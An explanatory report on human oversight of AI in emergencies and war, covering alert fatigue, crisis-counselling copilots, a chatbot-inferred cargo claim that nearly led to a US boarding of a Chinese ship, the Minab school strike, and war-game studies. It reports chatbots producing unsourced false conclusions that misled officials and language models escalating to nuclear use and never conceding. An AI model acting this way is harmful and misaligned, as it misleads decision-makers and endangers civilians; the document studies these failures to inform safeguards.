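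*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin unnoticed long before anything fails. Results may look fine for a while even after approval fatigue has set in, because in this example someone who approved every alert without reading it would be right 90% of the time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists some remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, they can give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and someone can audit a sample of their approvals. These steps also take time. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, 120 reasons take an hour, and the city needs another person. The city would do better to reduce the number of alerts first.

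### Filtering, delegation and rules set in advance

A filter sends people only the alerts that most need checking. In the table, a good filter lets two people catch almost as many errors as four. But a filter needs a signal of where the software is likely to be wrong, and under heavy cloud the satellite models' confidence did not provide one. If only two of the 60 alerts the filter picked were wrong, the reviewers would catch one error an hour, fewer than if they had picked alerts at random.

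The city can test the filter by reserving a few reviews for alerts it would have dropped. Using six of the 60 reviews each hour for this would take a tenth of the reviewers' time. They would find a missed error about every two hours if the filter were bad and about every ten hours if it were good, so a night or two of records should be enough to start telling the two apart.

Letting software take low-stakes actions on its own reduces the need for approval. It could take extra gauge readings, point a camera at a bridge or phone the duty officer without asking anyone, because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. On the night of the Honolulu flood, an automatic phone call when the stream rose at 8:25 p.m. would have needed no human judgement and might have brought someone in hours earlier. However, actions that are harmless individually can cause problems when there are too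 many of them. Putting every bus driver on standby leaves nobody to run the buses, and residents who get fifty warnings in a month may ignore the next one. The city therefore needs to limit the total number of actions as well as each one.

Telephone triage already relies on rules set in advance, much like the council's evacuation threshold. A nurse uses written guidelines to decide, from a short description, whether a caller needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or only care at home. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model picks the relevant guideline and works through its questions instead of judging the urgency itself. When language models made the decision directly, they recommended more urgent care than necessary in up to 50% of one group of test cases. The guideline system did so in at most 2% of them, and it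 rarely underestimated urgency.

That test used written intake notes, so it shows that the software could follow a rule once someone had written down the relevant facts. It can't show how the software would handle a caller who leaves out the most important symptom or whose problem fits no guideline.

The city could combine these approaches by letting the software take low-stakes, reversible steps by itself, apply agreed rules to situations the council has considered, and filter the remaining decisions for the two reviewers. The reviewers would then do different work from the software, a division that was associated with better results in the experiments on combining people and AI.

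### What a large civil emergency changes

A deferral rule needs an agreed measure of loss and a known person to send cases to, and a city may have neither in a large emergency. *Sensemaking AI* (Comes, 2026) examines this problem for crises that are complex, urgent and morally difficult. It draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's idea of "sensemaking", the process by which people work out together what is happening. On this view, people revise their understanding of the problem, and often their goals, as events unfold, rather than looking for the best solution to a fixed problem.

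In the Honolulu flood, for example, software designed to predict whether the stream would overflow could have been right all night without helping officials decide whether to deal with the stream or the dam first.

Each part of the deferral rule becomes harder to estimate:

- **The machine's loss.** Sensors fail, as the radar on Molokaʻi did, and events stop resembling past ones.
- **The person's loss.** Time pressure changes how people handle information. Comes cites research showing that decision-makers under such conditions can overlook or discard information, or fail to act on it. Early impressions can also become fixed, as they did on the Vincennes.
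- **The value of each outcome.** The dam's operator may want to release water that the people downstream don't want to receive. A principle such as helping the most vulnerable first doesn't tell software how much extra risk other residents should bear.
- **The cost of asking.** An evacuation may need the agreement of the city, the police and whoever runs the shelters. Three checks of five minutes each take fifteen minutes if each agency waits for the last.

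The people change as well, as staff go off shift, neighbouring counties send help and volunteers turn up. A rule tuned to one duty officer's reliability may be useless when an officer from another county takes over.

Research on designing AI around people has mostly studied simpler arrangements. Of the 101 papers Comes reviewed, 66 dealt with an AI supporting one person, and only 22 with several people using one or more AI systems. Comes classified the papers alone, so another reader might have sorted some differently, but the gap is large. AI systems that each work well for one agency could still cause trouble when the agencies act at once. For example, the evacuation software might send residents down a road that the police software has just closed.

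Comes proposes three design principles. Automation should leave people free to reinterpret the situation, control should cover the whole network of people and machines, and the values built into a system should be visible and open to revision. In practice, circuit breakers could stop one automated action from setting off a chain of others. A system could also have a planned fallback, in which it slows down, shows where its information came from, invites disagreement and returns the decision to people if necessary.

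The fallback gives more decisions to staff who already have too little attention to spare. If the flood software loses its gauges at midnight and returns every decision to the staff, two people must handle 120 alerts an hour with worse information than before. Slowing down could cost $1 million a minute. The fallback would need extra staff on call, or a crude rule for cases nobody can reach, such as evacuating the lowest streets when the gauges fail. An earthquake warning may arrive only seconds before the shaking, which leaves no time to return the decision to anyone. Comes presents these proposals as a research agenda and has not tested them.

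In Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the emergency managers Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello imagine an AI forecasting system that sends flood alerts directly to residents' phones while a navigation app offers them escape routes. People start leaving before officials have finished assessing the situation. The scenario is invented and can't establish how likely this is, but it shows that a city can apply a deferral rule only to software it controls. Kates and Martuscello want emergency managers to check the AI's predictions and routes. Doing this during a flood would take time, so a city would be wise to agree on routes and wording with the app companies beforehand.

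### What studies of triage and crisis counselling have measured

A useful trial would measure whether more people survived, recovered or got help in time, but the evaluations of AI in dispatch and triage described here did not. *DispatchMAS* (2025) summarises studies in which language models' triage decisions agreed moderately to strongly with those of paramedics. Agreement is an imperfect test because software scores higher for repeating a paramedic's mistake than for correcting it. Janiszewski and colleagues compared their system's recommendations with a set of test cases, which also does not show what would happen to real callers.

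*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examines AI in a working emergency service, a free WhatsApp helpline in India. From March 2025, counsellors could ask an AI copilot to draft a reply, which they could send, edit or discard. The counsellor decides when to involve the AI, which is the opposite of a deferral rule. The researchers interviewed 20 counsellors, watched eight at work, surveyed 56 and analysed messages from 108.

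Of the counsellors surveyed, 98% found the copilot helpful, 80% said it made them more efficient and 79% said it reduced their stress. Many of those interviewed used it when they were overloaded, often with several conversations at once. Some said it had flagged details they had missed, such as a husband's absence. However, the survey went only to counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, so it left out anyone who had quickly given up on the copilot.

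About 20% of the counsellors said the copilot was most helpful in the most dangerous cases, those involving suicide or self-harm, while 14% said it was least helpful there. Of those with less than six months' experience, 45% thought it helped keep clients safe, compared with 86% of those with more than three years. One new counsellor preferred to concentrate on a high-risk client and write the reply without waiting for a draft. The most experienced staff may be better at using the suggestions, or may handle more conversations at once. With only 56 respondents, the differences between groups are uncertain.

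Counsellors substantially edited 27,778 of the 94,209 messages, or about 29%, so they were clearly reading the AI's drafts in those cases. They removed a question from 55% of the edited messages and a statement of empathy from 33%, and added empathy to only 7%. The other 71% of messages include both drafts that counsellors rejected and drafts they sent almost unchanged, so the figures don't show how often counsellors approved a reply as it stood. The figures also don't show whether a reply went unchanged because the draft was good or because a busy counsellor had barely read it.

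The study did not measure client outcomes or compare the counsellors with an AI working alone, so it can show that staff accepted the tool but not that there was augmentation or synergy. Pham and colleagues report that earlier work at the same helpline found better counselling with the copilot on 23 measures of quality. They also cite a 2025 randomised trial of an AI system that assisted suicide-prevention counsellors, so researchers can run controlled experiments even in this setting.

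Counselling clients may also value a person's attention even if an AI could have written the same words, and a rule based on accuracy would miss this. In the earlier research at the helpline, about a fifth of the clients who suspected they were talking to an AI said they wanted a human. Most of the counsellors interviewed worried about authenticity, and one said of the AI's drafts, "They're still not my sentences".

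Pham and colleagues therefore suggest asking clients whether they are willing to talk to an AI. Those who are would go to an automated service, with a counsellor available if needed, and the rest would go directly to a person. Counsellors would have fewer clients and more time for each conversation. The researchers don't know whether this would work, and a person in distress at 3 a.m. might agree to whichever service answers first.

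## Military crises: two failures in 2026 and the evidence from war games

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship without knowing that a chatbot had supplied the reason for doing so. Counsellors at the Indian helpline, by contrast, knew which words came from the AI. On the first day of the war, American missiles destroyed an Iranian school that a military database still listed as a naval facility.

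Critics of military AI make three claims: that AI escalates conflicts more readily than people do, that it misleads the people it advises, and that it speeds up decisions until nobody has a chance to correct a mistake. Any of these could be true without the others, and the remedies differ. Picking a more cautious model doesn't prevent false reports, and labelling reports carefully doesn't give people time to correct mistakes in an order to strike a thousand targets in a day.

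### The Chinese ship

Everything public about the ship comes from a CNN report of 18 September 2026, which cites four anonymous sources. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate answer when asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Hindustan Times retells CNN's account in enough detail to follow the claim from person to person:

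1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of what it carried.
2. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
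4. Military officials took it for ordinary intelligence.
5. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off.

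The chatbot made the mistake, but the formatting hid where the claim came from. Until the analyst wrote the report, at least one person knew that the nuclear parts were a chatbot's inference. In the report, the claim looked like the work of an analyst who had read the manifest and the intercepts.

This matters because readers judge a claim partly by its source. Suppose nine in ten ordinary reports about cargo are right, but only half of a chatbot's unchecked conclusions are. A commander who wants to be 80% sure before boarding a foreign ship would act on an ordinary report but ask for more evidence before acting on a chatbot's conclusion. If the commander couldn't tell which was which, they would act on both.

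Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That seems right about the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer. It is less accurate about the officials who received the report, because they thought they were trusting a colleague. Training in when to doubt AI doesn't help people who don't know that AI is involved. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested, by contrast, knew whether their advice came from an algorithm.

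Poor intelligence work also long predates chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty and failed to ask where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the source. An analyst who had misread the manifest unaided could at least have shown which line led to the conclusion, whereas one who passed on a chatbot's answer might not have been able to show any source.

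#### What the late check did

People stopped the operation, so human oversight partly succeeded. But the analyst and the report's first readers had missed the error, and aircraft were already flying by the time someone caught it. Keating notes that CNN's account does not explain how anyone discovered the mistake. If the rules required someone to trace the claim to its source before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though late. But the discovery may have depended on one officer happening to be curious, in which case the next false report may get through.

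CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Nobody has published a count, so it is unclear whether catching this error was typical or lucky.

It is also hard to say how close the two countries came to fighting. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one anonymous source's opinion. A boarding would very probably have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, but we can only guess what China would have done next.

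The analyst could have written in one sentence that a chatbot had inferred the claim from the manifest and that nobody had checked it. Instead, the officials who stopped the operation had to find this out. A general label such as "AI-assisted" would be much less useful, because once analysts use AI to format nearly every report, the label no longer shows whether a chatbot reached the conclusion or only tidied up a person's. Specifying official software may not help much either. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that CNN could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, and that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones.

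The officials also had time to check, because a cargo ship is slow and would probably still have been within reach a few hours later.

### The school in Minab

A building doesn't move at all. On 28 February 2026 two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Other counts differ:

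| Source of the count | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children |
| UN and Iranian officials | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) |

The first and last of these figures come from Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the second from Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), and the third from Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

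As of late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its investigation. The following account is based largely on officials who described the investigation to reporters anonymously.

#### From an old label to a strike

The school building had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that a barrier separated it from the base by 2016, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the location had changed and recorded this, but in a system not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets.

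That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database's automated replacement is years behind schedule, and that people reviewed the building several times but nobody corrected the record. In early 2026, the database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The next stage involved Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, such as satellite images and radar signals, into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can use it to list and rank possible targets, match them with weapons and assess the damage afterwards. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war.

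The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. According to the Los Angeles Times, preparing such lists used to take hours, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

People still had to approve the strike. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, weapons planners, lawyers and commanders traditionally all take part, and they had several opportunities to catch the error:

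- **Warnings in the targeting system.** CNN reported in July that some Iranian target records carried warnings that they were out of date and needed review. Three sources said senior commanders approved some of those strikes anyway, and two said they did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied it.
- **Target vetting.** Commanders can ask for a separate check of the intelligence behind a target. This is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it.
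- **Civilian-harm review.** Specialists could have mapped the civilians around the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and nobody on the civilian-harm team reviewed this target. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had also decided not to involve it. It isn't clear that a review would have raised doubts about the site.

Involving many people protected the school less than it might seem, because most of them relied on the same record. A lawyer can correctly judge whether a Guard naval facility is a lawful target, and a weapons planner can correctly choose a missile for it, without either finding out that the facility is now a school. Extra reviewers help most when their errors differ, as was true of second opinions in the photograph-sorting experiments.

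#### The dispute over AI's part

In March, former military officials blamed the strike on the people who gather intelligence and build target lists, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error and that a closer look at satellite images, or even an internet search, might have prevented the strike. American officials also told the New York Times that month that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

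Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

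Reports also differ on what the AI inside Maven did. Military Times describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls it an add-on that helps people operate Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

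Much of this can be true at once. People left a false entry in a database, software moved it quickly onto a list of recommendations, and some of the people reading the list thought the software had checked it. Maven could have worked as Palantir intended and still have contributed to the failure, because some of its users misunderstood what it did.

The suggestion that AI might have caught the error is plausible, given how much public evidence there was, but the military does not seem to have been using AI for this kind of check. The check would also raise false alarms. If it flagged one in ten of the first day's 1,000 targets and each alarm took half an hour to investigate, that would be 50 hours of work. A few people could have done this in the week before the war if someone had planned for it.

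#### What speed had to do with it

Defense One concludes that the military was generating targets faster than people could validate them. Checking all 1,000 targets by hand, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, which is hard to fit into the last two days before a war. But the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and American leaders chose the date of the attack. The people responsible for the Minab record had about seven years to act on the analyst's note, while the captain of the Vincennes had under four minutes to identify an aircraft.

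So the error could have been corrected despite the speed. The hurry came from an order to hit a great many targets at once, which Maven made easier to carry out, and from the failure to check the records earlier. If CNN's sources are right, commanders were warned that some of the information was old and decided not to wait.

Speed takes away the chance to learn from one mistake before making the next. Suppose one target record in 500 contains an undetected error like the one at Minab. A force that strikes 20 targets a day will hit such a site about once every 25 days, and can stop after the first to recheck the remaining targets. A force that strikes 1,000 targets on the first day will hit about two such sites before anyone has investigated either.

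#### Changes to the targeting system

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Centcom has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

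Nobody completed a search for reasons not to strike the school, which is a different task from confirming that a target fits the plan. No public figures show how many wrong entries the new function finds or misses. The function would still miss a note like the analyst's unless someone connected it to the system holding the note. Staff expected Maven to catch stale information when it had no such function, and they may check even less now that it has one.

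### War games with language models

The chatbot that misread the manifest didn't recommend boarding the ship, and no public evidence shows that Maven started anything on its own. Researchers put language models in charge of imaginary governments to find out whether AI would escalate a crisis if it had the choice.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented nations and found that most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, which in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed details of the scenario. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, but the comparison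 with experts is still valuable because the newer studies described here don't include one.

#### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, across seven scenarios that included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and fear of a surprise attack. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

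In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The other side backed down after only 4 of 28 nuclear escalations.

The 95% figure covers the 20 games in which a player took any action at or above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale. Two of the higher actions are threats, one to destroy cities unless the enemy surrenders and the other a final warning, so a game could be counted even if no one used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. The other two cases resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes making a nuclear-level action more extreme than the player intended. GPT-5.2 had chosen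 a final warning in one game and several limited strikes in the other, and the rule turned both choices into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate, and that this reluctance gave way when defeat looked certain.

The deadline may not explain the whole effect, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the story can't be fully separated. However, GPT-5.2 also turned to nuclear weapons in the race for minerals, where the prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons or national survival. It said only that whoever held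 more territory at the deadline would take everything.

The deadlines limited the number of turns, but the models still went through the same assessment and prediction before each choice. The deadlines therefore show how a player behaves when it is about to lose for good, but not what happens when people have too little time to think.

The scoring favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a side with enough territory won the game. Nuclear strikes reduced a player's forces, but the score did not count dead civilians. In the games' stories, backing down would also drive away allies or invite further challenges. A concession could hardly ever help a player win under these rules, so the models' refusal to concede mostly shows that they were playing to win. The games don't show whether the models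 would concede more often if the score counted a destroyed city as a loss.

#### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with separate multiple-choice questions instead of a continuous game. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how alarming the description was. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

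Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

Part of the contrast with Payne's results comes from counting answers instead of games. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices, since each of two players chose an action in each of about 16 turns. If a player used nuclear weapons in 2% of choices, and each choice were independent, about 47% of games would include at least one use:

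1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

That is only half of 95%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the scoring, the threats Payne counted, and each side's escalation provoking the other's.

For anyone who wants advice from a model, its inconsistency is more worrying. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two staff officers could ask the same model the same question, and one would then recommend a nuclear threat to the commander while the other recommended restraint. Each would have a fluent rationale, and neither would know about the other answer unless they compared them. Consistent answers are not necessarily cautious, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

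The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take them into account.

#### A launch that cannot fail

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduces the game to its last move. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons. If that country launches them, the opponent disappears, nobody can retaliate and the model's side wins. The prompt includes the leadership's expectation of winning but nothing about civilians. Touchent tested nine models, with 30 runs for each combination of situation and language.

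Even when the model's side was already certain to win without a launch, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in every run in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When Touchent asked in Japanese, Sonnet's rate fell from 40% to zero and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 53% to 13%. Five of the nine models showed no such drop.

A further test on Sonnet traced the difference to the language it reasoned in. With the same English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Sonnet had launched in only 40% of runs without a language instruction, so the seemingly harmless instruction to write out its analysis in English more than doubled the rate.

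Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. That weakens the comparison with a real crisis, since destroying a rival in a board game doesn't make a person dangerous. But a real military staff might also leave out any mention of people, for example by asking only which option is most likely to succeed.

All three of the newer studies included GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the test:

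| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear force |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five possible responses | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against another model | Reached the level of a nuclear strike in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns | Reached that level in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | A final move that wins without retaliation | Launched in every run |

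These numbers measure different things, and no sensible adjustment would reduce them to a single tendency to escalate. How much a model escalates depends on what counts as winning, what the prompt leaves out and whether there is a next turn. A government that bought a model for its cautious score on one of these tests would know very little about how the model would behave in the government's own software, with the government's own instructions.

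### What people have done in real crises

Testing the claim that AI escalates more than people requires comparing the two, and the historical record is a poor basis for comparison. No state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, which looks far better than anything in Payne's games. Payne thinks fear may be part of the explanation. Kennedy and Khrushchev were intensely afraid during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while a language model may reason about nuclear war without fear to restrain it.

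But Payne also warns of survivorship bias, since we can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use. The sample is small too. If there had been 20 serious nuclear crises and none had ended in nuclear use, the true risk could still be as high as 14% per crisis. At that risk, all 20 would end without nuclear use about one time in 20. A fairer comparison would be to ask experienced officials to play Payne's game under the same scoring, though they might also escalate, since they would know the cities were imaginary.

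The best-known individual case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. Keating recounts that Petrov judged the alarm false and did not alert his superiors. People often cite him as the reason to keep a human in the loop. However, he is famous partly because he was right, and one officer's good judgement doesn't show how most officers would have acted. Human judgement also failed aboard the Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner despite having correct data in front of them.

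Models can also treat a warning as unreliable. In one of Payne's games, Claude received a prompt warning that the enemy might launch within hours. It noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and opened with the mildest action any model chose in the tournament, returning all forces to their starting positions. Gemini faced the same warning in another game and chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. One cautious move in one game is little reason to trust a model, just as Petrov's decision is little reason to trust every officer.

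Petrov did well to question whether the report was true, as did the officials who stopped the boarding. Nobody successfully did so for the school in Minab. The war games instead measure what a model does when it makes the decision itself, with no person to advise or mislead. A model that never recommended force in any of them could still misread a cargo manifest and lead people to send a boarding party.

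## Deciding whether and how fast to adopt a technology

American officials had decided to prepare target lists with Maven before it listed the school in Minab as a target. Adoption decisions like that one are easy to muddle because "should we adopt this?" contains several questions, and people can mistake a convincing answer to one for an answer to all of them.

### Four questions in one decision

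For a city considering flood-detection software, the questions divide like this:

| Question | Where AI can help | What people have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work here? | Running the software on the city's past storms, finding reports of failures elsewhere | Which mistakes matter most |
| Is it worth its costs? | Estimating the price, the staff time and the damage avoided | How much a life, a home or a needless evacuation counts |
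| Who bears the risk? | Estimating which streets the software serves badly | Whether those residents should bear it, and who can agree on their behalf |
| Can the city undo it? | Finding the exit terms in a contract, estimating the cost of going back | How much to pay to keep a way out |

AI can do much of the work of deciding whether to adopt a technology. Writing for the LSE Business Review, Lordan, Will and Krpan propose deciding whether to adopt an AI by comparing its results with those of the method it would replace, usually human judgement. In their 2022 review of hiring studies, algorithms chose better-performing and more diverse recruits than people did, although people felt much more negative about being hired that way. The comparison helps put an AI's errors in context. If a city's staff miss two floods in ten, software that misses one in ten is an improvement, even though its error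 rate may sound alarming on its own.

But a technology that reduces the total number of errors can still leave some people worse off. Suppose the staff would miss ten floods over the next twenty years, two of them in a valley with old gauges, and the software would miss five, all in that valley. The city as a whole would be safer, but the valley would be in more danger. The totals favour adoption, but the council must still decide whether to accept the added danger to the valley's residents for the sake of everyone else's safety, or to buy them new gauges first.

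The last question is easy to neglect because software looks easy to switch off. If the city lets its two experienced forecasters go after buying the system, it can no longer switch the system off without losing its forecasts.

### What a trial is worth

A trial lets the city find out whether the software works before committing to it. Suppose the system has a 70% chance of working, which would gain the city $10 million, and a 30% chance of failing, which would lose it $30 million. Committing now is worth, on average and in millions,

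0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

so the city would do better not to buy. Now suppose a trial costs $1 million and reveals for certain whether the system works. The city buys if it does and walks away if it doesn't:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6

The whole improvement comes from the city being able to refuse the software after seeing the trial's results, since the software itself is no better than before. A city that would buy it regardless of the results only adds the cost of the trial to a bad bet, and ends up at −3.

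A trial also takes time, during which the city goes without a system that may work. The next table varies the example to show when this delay matters.

| Situation | Commit now | Trial first | Never adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −2 | **6** | 0 |
| Delay cuts the gain from 10 to 1 | −2 | −0.3 | **0** |
| 90% chance of working, and delay cuts the gain from 10 to 7 | **6** | 5.3 | 0 |
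| The city can withdraw a failed system for a loss of 3 | **6.1** | 6 | 0 |
| Going without the system costs 12, and waiting for the trial costs 5 | **−2** | −2.6 | −12 |

In the second row the delay destroys nearly all of the gain, as it might with software that will be obsolete in a year. The trial is no longer worth running, but that doesn't justify committing now, which is still worth −2. Urgency favours immediate adoption only if the buyer is also fairly sure already, can withdraw cheaply, or faces serious harm by waiting. Where withdrawal is cheap, ordinary use can serve as the trial.

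Real trials also reveal less than this one. A bad system may pass if the trial year is dry. A trial that approves every good system but catches only two-thirds of the bad ones is worth 3 instead of 6. If it catches less than a third of the bad ones, the city would do better not to adopt the software at all than to run the trial and act on the result.

### People with a stake in the answer

The calculation assumes that whoever runs the trial wants to know the answer. This is doubtful for what Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang, two Harvard Business School professors, call "self-disruptive technologies", which improve an organisation's performance but erode the authority, discretion or legitimacy of the role that has to approve them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of their argument, *The Manager's AI Dilemma*, the approving manager may expect to monitor decisions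 they used to make, to lose discretion to an analytics team or to the software, and to have less influence over people and budgets even if they keep their job title. A procurement manager might therefore delay a tool that demonstrably cuts costs.

Such resistance is hard to tell from good judgement. An emergency manager who has watched one stream for twenty years has the most to lose from software that monitors it, and is also the most likely to know that the upper gauge sticks. The manager might ask for another year of trials out of self-interest, concern about the gauge, or both.

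In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised research on AI's productivity benefits, one covered its potential to displace workers, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies. The displacement video lowered managers' intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which means about two in three of those who saw it scored below the control group's average. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because more than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI.

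This fits self-disruption but doesn't confirm it. The video was about workers in general, so managers may have been worried about their teams rather than themselves. They also became less willing to hire, which looks more like general caution than an effort to protect staff from machines. And the researchers measured intentions a few minutes after a video, not what managers later bought.

Narayandas and Zhang recommend redefining the manager's role around harder judgements, giving the manager the right to override the software, presenting the software as an aid, promising a credible path to other work, and having a senior executive back the change. These steps might well win approval, but they would do so as readily for a bad system as for a good one. Giving the manager a right to override just to protect their standing can also make decisions worse when the software is already very accurate.

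Internal politics can also lead a firm to adopt a technology sooner. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* uses a formal model to show that when some staff resist a change, others are often aggrieved if it doesn't happen, so disagreement harms the firm whether or not it adopts.

Suppliers have the most obvious interest in adoption, since they are paid when the city buys. They also tend to hold most of the evidence on a new product. A chatbot's second opinion may be biased too, because the company behind it may also sell AI to governments, and most of the writing about the product may be the supplier's marketing. The city can test for bias by giving the chatbot the same documents with a different supplier name, or with the product described as an ordinary rule-based alarm, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

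#### Tools that nobody uses

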